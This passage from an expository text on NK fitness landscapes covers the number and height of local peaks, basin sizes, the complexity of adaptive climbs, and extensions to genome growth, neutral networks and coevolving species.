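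The formula leaves out terms that matter until K is very large, so it greatly overstates the ratio of peaks for blocks to peaks for random partners when there are 100 loci and K = 9. It implies a ratio of about ten billion, whereas the fuller expressions give about 5 × 10^19 peaks for blocks and 10^18 for the mean-field arrangement, a ratio of about 40. At K = 1, blocks have 1.8 million peaks and the mean-field arrangement has 200,000. A ring, where each locus has one neighbour as its partner, falls in between with about 550,000 if the contributions are normally distributed.

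In *An analysis of NK landscapes*, Buzas and Dinitz suggest why the tidier arrangements have more peaks. They split fitness into main effects, the average effects of each locus on its own, and interaction effects. For a given N and K, the total variance of each kind is the same in every arrangement where each locus appears in the same number of tables. These arrangements differ in how many separate interactions share the interaction variance.

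In the paired landscape, both tables of a pair contain the same two loci, so the landscape has only 50 interactions, each typically as strong as a main effect. A ring with K = 1 has 100 interactions, each with half the variance. A local peak below the highest one can exist only if interactions are strong enough to make a beneficial mutation harmful or a harmful one beneficial, and a few strong interactions do this more often than many weak ones. Buzas and Dinitz compared 20 arrangements of 50 loci at each of K = 3, 4 and 5 and found that the expected number of peaks fell as the number of interaction terms rose, with a correlation of −1.00 to two decimal places.

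The star arrangement, in which K central loci affect every contribution, is an exception to this pattern. Once the central loci are fixed, each outer locus has one better state, as at K = 0. The landscape therefore has at most one peak for each combination of central states, or at most 2^K in all, however many outer loci there are.

### Strength, clustering and concentration

The star is an extreme case, and a more general theory would predict the number of peaks from something biologists can measure. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, propose the correlation of fitness effects, γ, which compares the effects of the same change on two neighbouring strings. Without epistasis, the two effects are identical and γ is 1, while on an uncorrelated landscape γ is 0.

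In a standard NK landscape, γ is 1 − K/(N − 1). The effect of flipping a locus depends only on the tables that include it, and a second flip elsewhere redraws the values from a fraction K/(N − 1) of those tables on average. With 100 loci, γ is 0.99 at K = 1 and 0.91 at K = 9.

Ghafari and colleagues first consider unstructured landscapes, where fitness values are normally distributed and no locus or group of loci is special. Interactions can involve two loci, three or any larger number, in any mixture. Even so, the expected number of peaks depends only on N and γ:

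2^N × ∫ φ(x) Φ(x√((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))^N dx.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The variable x represents an advantage that a string has over all its neighbours, and Φ is then the chance that it beats any particular one. A peak must beat all N neighbours, so Φ is raised to the power N. When γ = 1, there is no shared advantage and each comparison is a coin toss, so the formula gives 2^N × (1/2)^N, or one peak. When γ = 0, it gives the familiar 2^N/(N + 1).

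They then keep the average epistasis the same but distribute it differently. Putting the interactions into separate blocks raises the number of peaks, by a factor of about 40 in the example with K = 9. They describe this effect as slight, but it is small only relative to the possible range, which runs from 1 to about 10^28 peaks on a landscape of 100 loci.

Confining epistasis to a few loci has a much larger effect. A locus that interacts with no others has one better state and does not multiply the number of peaks. If only some loci interact, they must interact more strongly to keep the average epistasis the same, so mild concentration can add peaks. Strong concentration reduces the number of peaks because so few loci still interact. At the extreme, 100 loci can have the same average epistasis as K = 1 if 10 or 11 of them all interact with one another and the rest do not interact. That group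 has only about 100 peaks on average, and the other loci add none.

| Arrangement of 100 loci | Expected peaks, epistasis as at K = 1 | Expected peaks, epistasis as at K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks | 1.8 million | 5 × 10^19 |
| Unstructured | 200,000 | 10^18 |
| Confined to one group of loci | about 100 | about 50 million |
| Star | at most 2 | at most 512 |

Ghafari and colleagues also compared their formula with measured landscapes of three to five loci. The average number of peaks was close to the unstructured model's prediction, but the block model fitted almost as well, so we cannot tell from landscapes this small which arrangement real genes have.

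The number of peaks on a landscape is a poor guide to their height. In a large star, each outer locus gets the better of two draws, so every peak has a fitness of about 2/3, as at K = 0. With 100 loci and K = 1, the higher of the star's two peaks averages about 0.68. A random walk on the paired landscape ends slightly higher than that, even though the landscape has, on average, more than a million peaks where the walk could stop.

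Across the more regular arrangements, however, fewer peaks do go with higher endpoints. Nowak and Krug found that, at a given K, walks generally end higher when there are more distinct interaction terms, and these arrangements also have fewer peaks. This is consistent with Kauffman and Weinberger's table, where walks at K = 8 reached 0.71 with random partners and 0.68 with adjacent ones.

### Why high peaks can be easier to reach

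A walk is more likely to end on some peaks than on others because some peaks have much larger basins of attraction. A peak's basin is the set of starting strings from which a climb ends there. On landscapes of 16 and 18 loci, *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008) found that higher peaks tend to have larger basins. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) reports that basin size grows exponentially with peak height.

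The paired landscape shows how such a relationship can arise. In a two-peaked pair, a greedy walk reaches the higher peak from three of the four states and the lower peak only if it starts there. Each pair on its lower peak therefore cuts the whole string's basin to a third of its size but reduces fitness by only about 0.003. Because the reductions in basin size multiply while the fitness losses add, basin size falls exponentially as peak height declines.

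With 17 two-peaked pairs, the global peak's basin covers (3/4)^17 of all strings, or about 0.75%. That is about 1,000 times the size of the average basin, but a greedy walk from a random start still ends at one of the other 131,000 peaks more than 99 times in 100.

The advantage of high peaks also depends on the rule for choosing each step. On the paired landscape, a random adaptive walk is equally likely to end on either peak of a two-peaked pair, so it is equally likely to end on any of the 131,000 peaks. In larger blocks, random walks end on higher peaks more often than lower ones, but this bias is weaker than in greedy walks.

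Raising K weakens the effect. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* points out that the number of peaks increases rapidly, which leaves the global peak with a smaller share of the landscape. *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* (2011) reports that the differences between large and small basins also shrink. It studied variants of the model in which some changes do not affect fitness. These ties made basins larger and fewer, but weakened the link between a basin's size and the height of its peak.

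High peaks may also lie close together. At K = 2, Kauffman and Weinberger found that the highest peaks were nearest to one another and had the largest basins. They compared this landscape to the Massif Central, a highland region of France. As K increased, this clustering soon disappeared, while the link between peak height and basin size weakened more slowly.

The peaks of the paired landscape cluster this way. They all agree at every pair that has only one peak, so two randomly chosen peaks differ at about 17 loci, whereas two random strings differ at about 50. A peak with one pair in the wrong state is only two changes away from the global peak and almost as high. A search that could also change two loci at once would correct every such pair and stop only at the global peak.

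### When the highest peak is out of reach

Some starting strings cannot reach the global peak through any series of single improvements. On the paired landscape, any pair that starts on its lower peak stays there, whatever happens at other loci. Hwang and colleagues prove a more general version for blocks, adjacent partners and random partners. If K is fixed at 1 or more, then as N grows the landscape becomes almost certain to contain a pair of loci that blocks the way, whatever the state of the other loci. The chance that any uphill path leads from a string to its exact opposite, with every locus flipped, therefore falls exponentially with N.

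By this measure, low-K landscapes can be less accessible than uncorrelated ones. With 100 loci and K = 99, the chance of a direct uphill path to the global peak from the opposite string is roughly ln N/N, or about 5%. On the paired landscape it is (2/3)^50, less than two in a billion. But this is a strict test, and a population can do well without such a path. Walks on the paired landscape end within about 0.025 of the global peak on average, while walks at K = 99 stop far below theirs.

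Some other landscapes have many peaks, each with a guaranteed large basin. Pahujani and Krug describe landscapes with diminishing returns, where the benefit of adding a mutation never increases as other mutations accumulate. Suppose a peak on such a landscape carries 50 mutations. Removing any one of them lowers fitness, so each helps even when the other 49 are present. With diminishing returns, each must help at least as much when fewer of the others are present. A population that starts with none of the 50 can therefore add them in any order, and each step will raise fitness.

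The same reasoning applies to a string that carries all 50 mutations and some extra ones, which it can lose in any order. With 100 loci, the two groups together contain at least 2 × 10^15 strings with an uphill path to the peak. That is a tiny fraction of the 10^30 possible strings, although early simulations suggest that the real basins are often much larger. A walk from one of these strings may also end at a different peak, since the same string may have uphill paths to several. Pahujani and Krug show that diminishing returns can arise when mutations have additive effects on a single trait and fitness levels off or declines as the trait increases, but nobody yet knows how common such landscapes are in biology.

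## Can a climb on a low-K landscape take exponentially long?

A search that accepts only improvements can fail by stopping at a poor local peak, as walks at high K do. It can also fail by improving for so long that it never reaches a peak, even on a landscape that has only one. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, note that the second failure is less well known. It happens when the number of steps grows exponentially, doubling each time the string gains some fixed number of loci.

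A population on such a landscape would have a fitter neighbour throughout any practical period of observation. Its fitness would still have an upper bound and no new loci would appear, so improvement would be open-ended only in that it would not stop during that period.

Neither failure implies the other. The landscape of 50 separate pairs has more than a million peaks on average, but each pair has only four states and can improve at most three times, so no climb takes more than 150 steps. It can also be hard to tell from observation whether a climb has ended. Kauffman and Weinberger assumed that maturation stops at a local peak when they estimated K for antibodies. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, objects that nobody had tested all the single mutants of the matured antibodies to confirm this.

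### The global peak and the nearest peak

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a program can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as N² or N³.

The standard question about the global peak is whether any string on a given landscape has at least a certain fitness. A "yes" is easy to check by computing the fitness of one such string. Problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly make up the class NP, and the hardest of them are NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, but most computer scientists believe none exists. Edward Weinberger showed in 1996 that the question is NP-complete for NK landscapes with K of 3 or more, and others extended the proof to K = 2 in 2000. At K = 1, a program can find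 the global peak quickly because each locus has a single partner, so a group of connected loci contains at most one loop. The program can try both states of one locus on the loop and, for each, work inwards from the ends of the branches.

Biologists showed little interest in these results, since a population can do well without reaching the global peak. For an adaptive walk, the relevant problem is finding any local peak, which belongs to a class called polynomial local search (PLS). In a PLS problem, a program can quickly produce a starting candidate, score any candidate, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. Each step is easy, but the number of steps may be enormous. The hardest problems in the class are called PLS-complete, and most researchers believe that they have no polynomial-time solution either.

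In 2013 Kaznatcheev proved that finding a local peak on an NK landscape is PLS-complete if K is 2 or more. If PLS-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time, as is usually believed, then no process can find a local peak on every such landscape in polynomial time, even with sex, drift and large mutations. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) therefore divides landscapes into easy ones, where a population can find a local peak in a moderate number of steps, and hard ones, where this takes an infeasible amount of time.

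### Turning a logic problem into a landscape

The 2013 proof starts from weighted 2-SAT, which computer scientists already knew to be PLS-complete. The problem consists of switches that can be 0 (off) or 1 (on) and a list of weighted conditions, each involving two switches. For example, the condition "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off" might have a weight of 5. The score is the total weight of the conditions that hold, and the aim is to find a setting of the switches that no single flip can improve.

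Kaznatcheev assigns one locus to each switch and one to each condition. The partners of a condition's locus are the loci of the two switches in that condition, so K = 2. In the example, the table entry for a condition's locus is 5 if the condition holds and 0 if not, plus 1 if the locus itself is in state 1. The switches' tables contain only zeros.

Because of that extra 1, every condition locus is in state 1 at any local peak. Once they all are, flipping one back always lowers fitness, so only the switches can change. Each switch flip then changes fitness by exactly as much as it changes the score in the logic problem. The uphill paths on the landscape are therefore the same as the improving paths in the logic problem.

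Some weighted 2-SAT problems have starting points from which every improving path to a local optimum is exponentially long, so some K = 2 landscapes have such starting points too. This result does not depend on any unproven assumption about PLS. It applies to greedy, random and reluctant walks because they all follow improving paths.

Even with K = 2, one switch can appear in any number of conditions and so affect any number of contributions, which means these landscapes are not sparse in every respect. The proof also gives little idea of what such a long climb looks like.

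### A single peak behind a very long climb

A simpler construction shows how a climb can become so long. Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, starts with two loci and fitness values of 2 for 00, 3 for 01, 4 for 10 and 6 for 11. A greedy walk from 00 goes to 10 and then to 11, which takes two steps. He then adds two more loci, which act as controls:

| First two loci | Controls 00 | Controls 10 | Controls 01 | Controls 11 |
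|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 01 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 11 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 12 |

With both controls at 0, the original landscape is unchanged. Switching on either control raises fitness by only 1 until the walk reaches the old peak, while the best change to the first two loci raises it by at least 2, so a greedy walk climbs the old landscape first. At the old peak, only the controls can still improve fitness, and the walk switches on one and then the other. With both controls on, the original landscape reappears as a mirror image, raised by 10. The string 11, formerly the peak, now has the lowest fitness of the four, and 00 has the highest. The full walk is

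0000 → 1000 → 1100 → 1110 → 1111 → 0111 → 0011,

and fitness rises from 2 through 4, 6, 8, 12 and 14 to 16. The first locus switches on in the first step and off again in the fifth, and each change raises fitness by 2. This is possible because of sign epistasis: the locus is better on when the controls are off, and better off when they are on. There is no reciprocal sign epistasis, so the landscape has only one peak.

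The same procedure works on any landscape built this way. If a greedy climb takes t steps, then with two more controls it takes t steps to reach the old peak, two to switch on the controls, and t more on the mirrored landscape, for a total of 2(t + 1). The climb takes 2 steps with 2 loci, 6 with 4, 14 with 6 and 30 with 8. With 2n loci it takes 2^(n+1) − 2 steps. For 100 loci, that is about 2.25 × 10^15 steps, which would take about 71 years at a million steps a second.

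Yet the peak is always two changes from the start. In the table, a walk could go from 0000 to 0010 to 0011, and both steps raise fitness. A greedy walk misses this path because the first step gains 1 and a different step gains 2. Kaznatcheev proves that on any landscape without reciprocal sign epistasis, every string has an uphill path to the peak that changes each wrong locus exactly once. But a searcher who compares only immediate neighbours cannot recognise that path. Long climbs do not require an unlucky start, since one random starting string in four leads to a greedy walk of at least 2^n steps.

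Other rules take far fewer steps. Every string is fitter with the newest pair of controls on, so a random adaptive walk soon switches them on and never switches them off. The previous pair then has a fixed best state, and so on down the string. Flipping the next locus to settle is always one of the available improvements, and the walk picks it with probability at least 1/N. A random walk therefore needs at most about N² steps on average, or 10,000 with 100 loci.

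Strimbu (2019), in *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, simulated a population of 200 organisms on the 20-locus version, where a greedy walk takes 2,046 steps. In one run, the population first moved away from the peak, from differing at two loci to differing at about eight, and reached it after about 2,900 generations. On a smooth landscape with 20 loci, populations reached the peak after about 750 generations. Strimbu considers the 2,900 generations consistent with the predicted 2,046 steps, but the population must have taken shortcuts off the greedy path. With one mutation per hundred births, about 5,800 mutations arose in that time, and only about one in 20 would have hit the locus that a greedy walk changes next, which allows fewer than 300 greedy steps.

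This landscape also does not have a low K. Kaznatcheev proves that the average number of interactions per locus must increase as the string grows. With 100 loci, each must interact with at least 12 others on average.

### How few interactions are enough?

To find out which sparse landscapes rule out exponentially long climbs, researchers draw the loci as points and join those that interact. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, proved that if the interactions are pairwise, each locus has two states and the graph is a tree (it has no loops), then no climb takes more than N(N + 1)/2 steps, whichever improvement the walk takes at each step. For 100 loci, the limit is 5,050 steps. A similar quadratic limit holds if no locus interacts with more than two others, which covers the ring with K = 1.

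Small changes remove the guarantee. With three states per locus instead of two, a climb can be exponentially long even when the loci are joined in a simple line. The guarantee also fails with two states on some graphs that contain loops, even if no locus interacts with more than three others.

Pathwidth measures how far these graphs depart from a line. Its definition places the loci in a row of overlapping groups, so that each pair of interacting loci shares a group and each locus appears only in consecutive groups. The pathwidth is the smallest possible size of the largest group, minus one. A line has a pathwidth of 1.

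A sensible rule for choosing steps might avoid an exponentially long climb, so later work looked for sparse landscapes on which even the greedy rule, steepest ascent, takes exponentially long. *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019) gave the first example, with a pathwidth of 7. Kaznatcheev and van Marle (2024) reduced this to 4 in *Exponential Steepest Ascent from Valued Constraint Graphs of Pathwidth Four*. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2025) reduced it to 2, the lowest value possible, in *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints*. Their landscape has 6n loci, each interacting with at most three others, and a greedy walk takes 7(2^n − 1) steps to reach the only peak. With 96 loci, that is 458,745 steps.

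Random walks are also fast there, as on the recursive landscape, because the loci can be ordered so that each one's best state is determined once the earlier ones are in place. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, prove that random walks and several other common methods are fast on all landscapes with such an order. A population that waits for rare mutations behaves more like a random walk than a greedy one, so these examples are weak evidence about evolution.

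On the landscape that Kaznatcheev and Volgering published in 2026, every rule for choosing uphill steps takes exponentially long, because only one uphill path leads from the starting string. The landscape consists of blocks of eight loci in a chain. The top block makes four changes, the last of which alters conditions for the block below. The lower block must then complete its climb before the top block can change again. The top block makes four more changes, which send the lower block all the way back, and then makes two final changes. If the lower blocks take t steps each time, the total is 2t + 10. One block therefore takes 10 steps, two take 30, three take 70, and m blocks take 10(2^m − 1). Two control loci in each block remove shortcuts by preventing changes out of turn.

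The climb takes 40,950 steps with 96 loci and about 1.1 × 10^16 with 400, even though the final string differs from the starting one at only six loci. No locus interacts with more than five others. The interactions can be written as tables with at most two partners per locus, so this is an NK landscape with K = 2, but its table entries are carefully chosen rather than random.

| Interaction pattern | Length of climbs |
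|---|---|
| None (K = 0) | At most N steps |
| Tree, two states per locus | At most N(N + 1)/2 steps |
| Line, three states per locus | Some can be exponential |
| Pathwidth 2, two states per locus | Greedy climbs can be exponential |
| Pathwidth 3, two states per locus | All climbs from a given start can be exponential |

Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that landscapes with a pathwidth of 2 have a short climb from every starting string.

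A landscape with a long climb can still be easy to solve by other means. A program that can read the fitness tables easily finds the global peak of the 400-locus landscape. It moves along the row of groups and records the best result so far for each of the 16 possible states of four loci. An adaptive walk takes 10^16 steps because it only compares a string with its neighbours.

### Are long climbs typical?

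These worst-case results prove that some K = 2 landscapes have exponentially long climbs, but not that such landscapes are common. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with 96 loci and K = 2, walks took only about 46 steps.

A simple limit explains why random landscapes behave so differently. The number of steps in a climb cannot exceed the total fitness available divided by the smallest possible gain. Suppose a landscape has 100 loci with adjacent partners and K = 2, and fitness is the sum of the contributions rather than their average. Flipping a locus changes three tables, and the effect depends on the states of four other loci, so each locus has 16 possible effects and the landscape has 1,600. The smallest of 1,600 random effects is typically about 0.0006, and the total fitness cannot exceed 100. On a typical landscape of this kind, no climb can therefore take more than about 180,000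 steps, whatever rule chooses the steps. This limit grows roughly as N², so exponentially long climbs practically never occur on large random landscapes of this kind.

This limit doesn't apply to the landscapes with long climbs because their effects differ enormously in size. In Kaznatcheev and Volgering's chain, the strongest interactions in each block are about twice as strong as those in the block below. With 50 blocks, the strongest interactions are about 10^18 times as large as the smallest gain. Kaznatcheev suspects that earlier researchers missed long climbs because they drew all their contributions from the same distribution, which makes such a range very unlikely.

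Finding the global peak may also be easier on random landscapes than NP-completeness suggests. *An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes* (Gao and Culberson, 2002) examines whether any string scores 1 in every table when all table entries are 0 or 1. When K = 2 and more than three of the eight entries in each table are 0, large landscapes almost always contain two tables that cannot both give a 1, and a program can find such a pair in linear time. The paper's experiments suggest that the remaining cases are mostly easy too. Checking for a perfect string is a narrower problem than finding the highest fitness when no string is perfect, and the results do not concern the length of climbs.

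The fitness landscapes of real organisms need not resemble random ones. Kaznatcheev notes that biologists have measured complete landscapes for only a handful of genes at a time and have almost no data on how fitness is distributed over large landscapes. A long climb requires mutations that differ greatly in their effects, which real genomes can have. It also requires interactions that switch the same loci back and forth in a precise order, and these proofs give no reason to expect that in a genome.

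### Many steps with little gain

Even when a climb is exponentially long, most of its steps may be too small to matter. If fitness lies between 0 and 1, a climb of 10^16 steps gains less than 10^−16 per step on average.

Measuring each gain relative to current fitness makes the comparison fairer, because selection acts on relative advantages. Kaznatcheev calculates how long a greedy walk can last while its best available step still raises fitness by more than a fraction s. The limit is

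(1 + 1/s) × ln(highest fitness / smallest gain).

If the highest fitness is 10^15 times the smallest gain, a greedy walk takes at most about 3,500 steps to reach a string that no single change can improve by more than 1%, though it may never reach an exact peak.

Gains need not vanish quickly after that. In the recursive construction, every greedy step adds 2 or 4 to fitness, and fitness after t steps is about 2.5t, so the relative gain per step is roughly 1/t. It is about 1% after 100 steps and one part in a million after a million steps. This power-law decline is much slower than an exponential one. Kaznatcheev also proves that, if the usual belief about PLS is right, no process can make the best available gain shrink exponentially fast on every K = 2 landscape. He connects this with the slow, continuing gains in a long-running experiment on bacteria.

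Population size also limits the climb. Selection has little effect on a fitness advantage smaller than about one divided by the population size, the threshold Drossel gives for drifting off a peak. On the recursive landscape, a population of a million that somehow followed the greedy path would reach this threshold after roughly a million steps. With 100 loci, more than 99.9% of the path would still remain, but from then on chance would affect the population's direction as much as selection.

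## What could keep improvement going beyond a fixed landscape?

A climb on an NK landscape cannot raise fitness above 1, and it cannot add or remove loci. Researchers have changed the model in ways that might remove these limits, such as letting the string gain loci, letting populations drift among equally fit strings, and letting other species reshape the landscape. Kauffman later argued that no model with a fixed list of possibilities can represent evolution.

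### Adding loci

The NK model defines fitness as the sum of the loci's contributions divided by N, which keeps the average K = 0 peak at 2/3 however long the string is. If fitness is the undivided sum, the average peak is 2N/3, which is about 67 with 100 loci and 667 with 1,000. Longer strings can then be fitter, and fitness has no upper bound as long as the string can keep growing.

Whether to average or add the loci's contributions is a modelling choice. Averaging suits a part that takes over a share of an existing job, while adding suits a part that does a new job. Even when contributions are added, each new locus matters less to selection as the string grows, because selection acts on relative advantages. A typical new locus at the K = 0 peak raises fitness by a fraction 1/N, or 1% with 100 loci and 0.01% with 10,000. In a population of a million, chance would rival selection on a new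 locus once the string had about a million loci. If each contribution multiplied fitness instead of adding to it, the relative advantage of a new locus would not shrink as the string grew. The NK model assumes a rule for combining contributions, so it cannot be used to determine which of these cases applies to real genomes.

A growing genome can also raise its average fitness if it keeps only some of the new genes. Altenberg (1994), in *Evolving Better Representations through Selective Genome Growth*, simulated this with a version of the NK model that separates genes from the functions they affect. There are 31 functions, each with a score between 0 and 1, and fitness is the average of the 31 scores. Altenberg gives a function a score of 0 until some gene affects it. The genome then grows in four steps:

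1. The program creates a gene in a random state. It chooses how many functions the gene affects, with every number from 1 to 31 equally likely, picks those functions at random and redraws their scores.
2. If the new gene lowers fitness, the program discards it and tries another.
3. If the program keeps the gene, the whole genome takes a greedy walk to a local peak.
4. The program repeats these steps until the genome has 31 genes.

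Early on, a gene that affects many functions is useful because it gives scores to functions that had none. Later, such a gene does more harm than good because it redraws scores that are already high. The table shows the chance that a new gene raises fitness, calculated with Altenberg's formula. The columns give the average score of the affected functions before the gene is added.

| Functions affected | Average score 0.5 | Average score 0.7 | Average score 0.9 |
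|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% | 0.45% |
| 5 | 50% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.3% | 0.00003% |

In Altenberg's simulations, the average number of functions that a newly accepted gene affected fell from about 16 towards 1, although the supply of candidate genes never changed. Later genes therefore interacted little with the rest of the genome, as they would at low K, even though nobody had set K low. Fitness kept rising as the genome grew. When the program accepted every candidate gene, fitness rose little once all the functions had genes.

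The genomes that grew selectively reached an average fitness of about 0.89. The peaks of K = 0 landscapes with 31 loci average 0.667, with a standard deviation of 0.042. Altenberg calculates that finding a peak as high as 0.89 would require sampling more than two million such landscapes, whereas growing a genome took about 3,000 fitness evaluations.

The advantage comes from having more options. A genome of n genes allows only n single-gene changes, but a new gene can affect any combination of functions. This is clearest in a simpler version where each gene affects exactly one function. The program tries each new gene on every function that still lacks one, in both states, and keeps the best result. The first gene gets the best of 62 draws, the second the best of 60, and the last the best of two. Expected fitness is 0.945 after 992 evaluations, even though no genes interact.

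Altenberg found that landscapes built by selective growth had fewer peaks and larger basins than landscapes with the same pattern of interactions but random fitness values. In 77% of 304 grown landscapes, the final genotype was fitter than any peak reached by climbs from 250 other starting points. K may therefore be a poor predictor of how high a real organism's peaks are, because the organism's history also shapes the landscape.

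In *The Role of Gene Origin in the Evolution of Evolvability* (2015), Altenberg argues that copying a gene adds a new position that can vary, and makes further mutations and further copies in that gene family more likely. Selection on which genes enter the genome therefore influences which variations can arise later. Altenberg was replying to a reviewer for the journal *Evolution*, who objected that biologists can treat a new gene as an ordinary mutation, from a "zero" state at a locus that was always there.

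The reviewer's description does, however, fit the 1994 simulation. One could list every gene the program might create, mark each as present or absent, and treat the growth of the genome as a walk on a much larger fixed landscape. Fitness on that landscape still cannot exceed 1, because the 31 functions and their range of scores never change. Improvements also become rarer as scores approach 1. A new gene that affects one function with a score of 0.99 has a one in 100 chance of improving it. To improve beyond the limit of 1, the genome would have to acquire new functions, and the model has no rule for what those might be or how much they would be worth.

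### Drifting along level ground

*Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) recounts that biologists came to question the picture of isolated peaks because they observed that most molecular mutations leave an organism's traits unchanged. A population that no single mutation can improve may still be able to move, through mutations that don't affect fitness, to a string that a single mutation can improve.

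In some variants of the NK model, neighbouring strings often tie in fitness. In the NKp model, which *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* credits to Barnett, each entry in the fitness tables is 0 with probability p. In the NKq model, each entry takes one of q equally spaced values, so strings with different entries often have the same total. Ties are most common when q = 2, where every entry is 0 or 1. With adjacent partners and K = 2, a single change to a random string leaves fitness unchanged 31% of the time in the NKq model with q = 2, and 53% of the time in the NKp model with p = 0.9.

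The two variants differ in where neutral changes occur. In the NKp model, a change is neutral only if every contribution it redraws is 0 before and after, so neutral changes become rare as fitness rises. In the NKq model, a gain in one contribution can cancel a loss in another, so fit strings can have neutral neighbours too. *A comparison of neutral landscapes* found significant structural differences between the two models. These differences may be one reason for the disagreement that *Human search in a fitness landscape* describes among studies of neutral variants about how neutrality changes a landscape. The studies agree that neutrality affects search in ways that the usual measures of ruggedness miss.

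Newman and Engelhardt introduced the NKq model in *Effects of neutral selection on the evolution of molecular species* and simulated a climber that accepts any single change that does not lower fitness. The climber wanders through a neutral network, a connected set of equally fit strings, until it finds a neighbour on a higher network. Its fitness rises in steps separated by long pauses, which lengthen as higher networks become scarcer. On landscapes with 20 loci and K = 4, climbers reached a higher average final fitness when neutrality was greater. Strings need not be exactly equal in fitness to be effectively neutral, because selection can't act on a difference so small that new mutations arrive before selection has had any effect.

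Neutral networks also explain why the climb ends. The largest networks run through the whole space, so every string is close to one. A climber on such a network can drift almost anywhere and will probably find a way up. Fitter networks tend to be smaller, and eventually the climber reaches one that occupies only a limited region, where it can get no higher than the best string within reach. On average, the climbers' final fitness closely followed that of the fittest network that still spanned the space.

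Part of the gain in these simulations comes from restricting the table entries to 0 and 1, not from drift. The restriction raises the variance of each contribution from 1/12 to 1/4, which moves the peaks further from the average. At K = 0, where no climber can get stuck, this alone raises the average peak from 0.667 to 0.75. A better test would compare a climber that accepts neutral changes with one that rejects them on the same landscape.

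Neutral networks may also restrict novelty. Newman and Engelhardt treat each network as one molecular structure. As strings get longer, larger-than-average networks contain nearly all the strings but make up a shrinking share of the networks. Evolution is therefore very unlikely to find most possible structures, even though neutral mutations make it easier to move between the common ones.

### When other species reshape the landscape

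A climb might also continue if the landscape kept changing. Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, extended the NK model to several species that affect one another. In their example, a frog evolves a sticky tongue, which makes slippery feet an advantage for the fly. In their NKC model, each locus depends on K other loci in its own species and on C loci in every species it interacts with. With one partner species, each locus's fitness table has 2^(K+1+C) rows.

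The species take turns trying a random single change, and each keeps a change that raises its own fitness while the others stay the same. They go on adapting to one another unless they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no species can improve through a single change until another species changes.

Two species with 24 loci each soon reached an equilibrium when K was roughly above C, but took very long when it was below. In runs of 250 generations, average fitness was highest at low K when C was 1, but at high K when C was 20. With C at 20, a species with a higher K did better while the pair was still changing, and so did its partner.

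The size of the disturbances helps explain this reversal. When a partner changes one locus, it redraws on average C of a species' 24 contributions. The new values average 0.5, so a species with a fitness of 0.7 loses about 0.008 when C is 1 and 0.167 when C is 20. At K = 0, the species' next improvement changes only one of its own contributions and can add at most 1/24, or 0.042, to its fitness. At K = 16, it redraws 17 contributions and can recover much more in one step. Small steps work well for a low-K species on a fixed landscape, but they can't make up for the losses when a partner keeps undoing them.

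Adding species has a similar effect to raising C. Kauffman and Johnsen ran simulations with K = 10 and C = 2 in which every species interacted with all the others. Systems with four species reached equilibrium within 2,000 generations, but systems with eight or sixteen species had not done so after 8,000. The sixteen species fluctuated around an average fitness only slightly above 0.5, and some fell below 0.4 at times. As a rough guide, an ecosystem settled quickly if K was greater than C times the number of species.

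Real species interact directly with only some of the others, so Kauffman and Johnsen also placed 25 species on a grid where each interacted with at most four neighbours. With C = 1, average fitness was highest when K was between 8 and 10, whereas Kauffman and Weinberger's walks on fixed landscapes had ended highest at K = 2 to 4. Ecosystems with K of 8 or less did not settle within 200 generations, while those with K of 14 or more settled quickly at lower fitness. A pair of species had higher fitness if its K was closer to the 8 to 10 range than the rest of the ecosystem's was.

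Kauffman and Johnsen suggested that selection might therefore tune ecosystems to the boundary between frozen and chaotic behaviour, which they called the edge of chaos. They were cautious about this because they had not let C or the number of partners evolve as well. The best K also depended on the details of the model. In a version with population growth, where species had up to eight neighbours, populations were largest at K = 4.

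Coevolution can produce improvements forever without lasting progress. Suppose a frog and a fly have one locus each. The frog's fitness is 0.9 when the two loci match and 0.3 when they differ, and the fly's is the reverse. Starting from a match, the fly changes and gains 0.6, while the frog loses 0.6. The frog then changes to restore the match. After two moves each, both species are back where they began. Every move improves the fitness of the species that makes it, but each species' average fitness over the cycle stays at 0.6.

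On a fixed landscape, every step raises the same quantity, so gains accumulate. In the NKC model, a step raises a species' fitness only against its partners' current states, and their later changes can erase the gain. Biologists call this continual adaptation without lasting progress the Red Queen, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Kauffman and Johnsen describe their ecosystem of sixteen species as showing "no accumulation of improvement". The number of possible states is also finite. Two species with 24 loci each have 2^48 joint states, so a pair that never settles must eventually return to one it has already been in.

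Level fitness doesn't rule out progress of another kind. For example, foxes and rabbits could both become faster while foxes catch the same share of rabbits as before. The NKC model has nothing that corresponds to speed, only loci that switch between two states, so it can't show whether coevolution produces gains like these. Even if it does, both species could keep getting faster only until they reached the limits of their bodies.

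### Possibilities that nobody can list in advance

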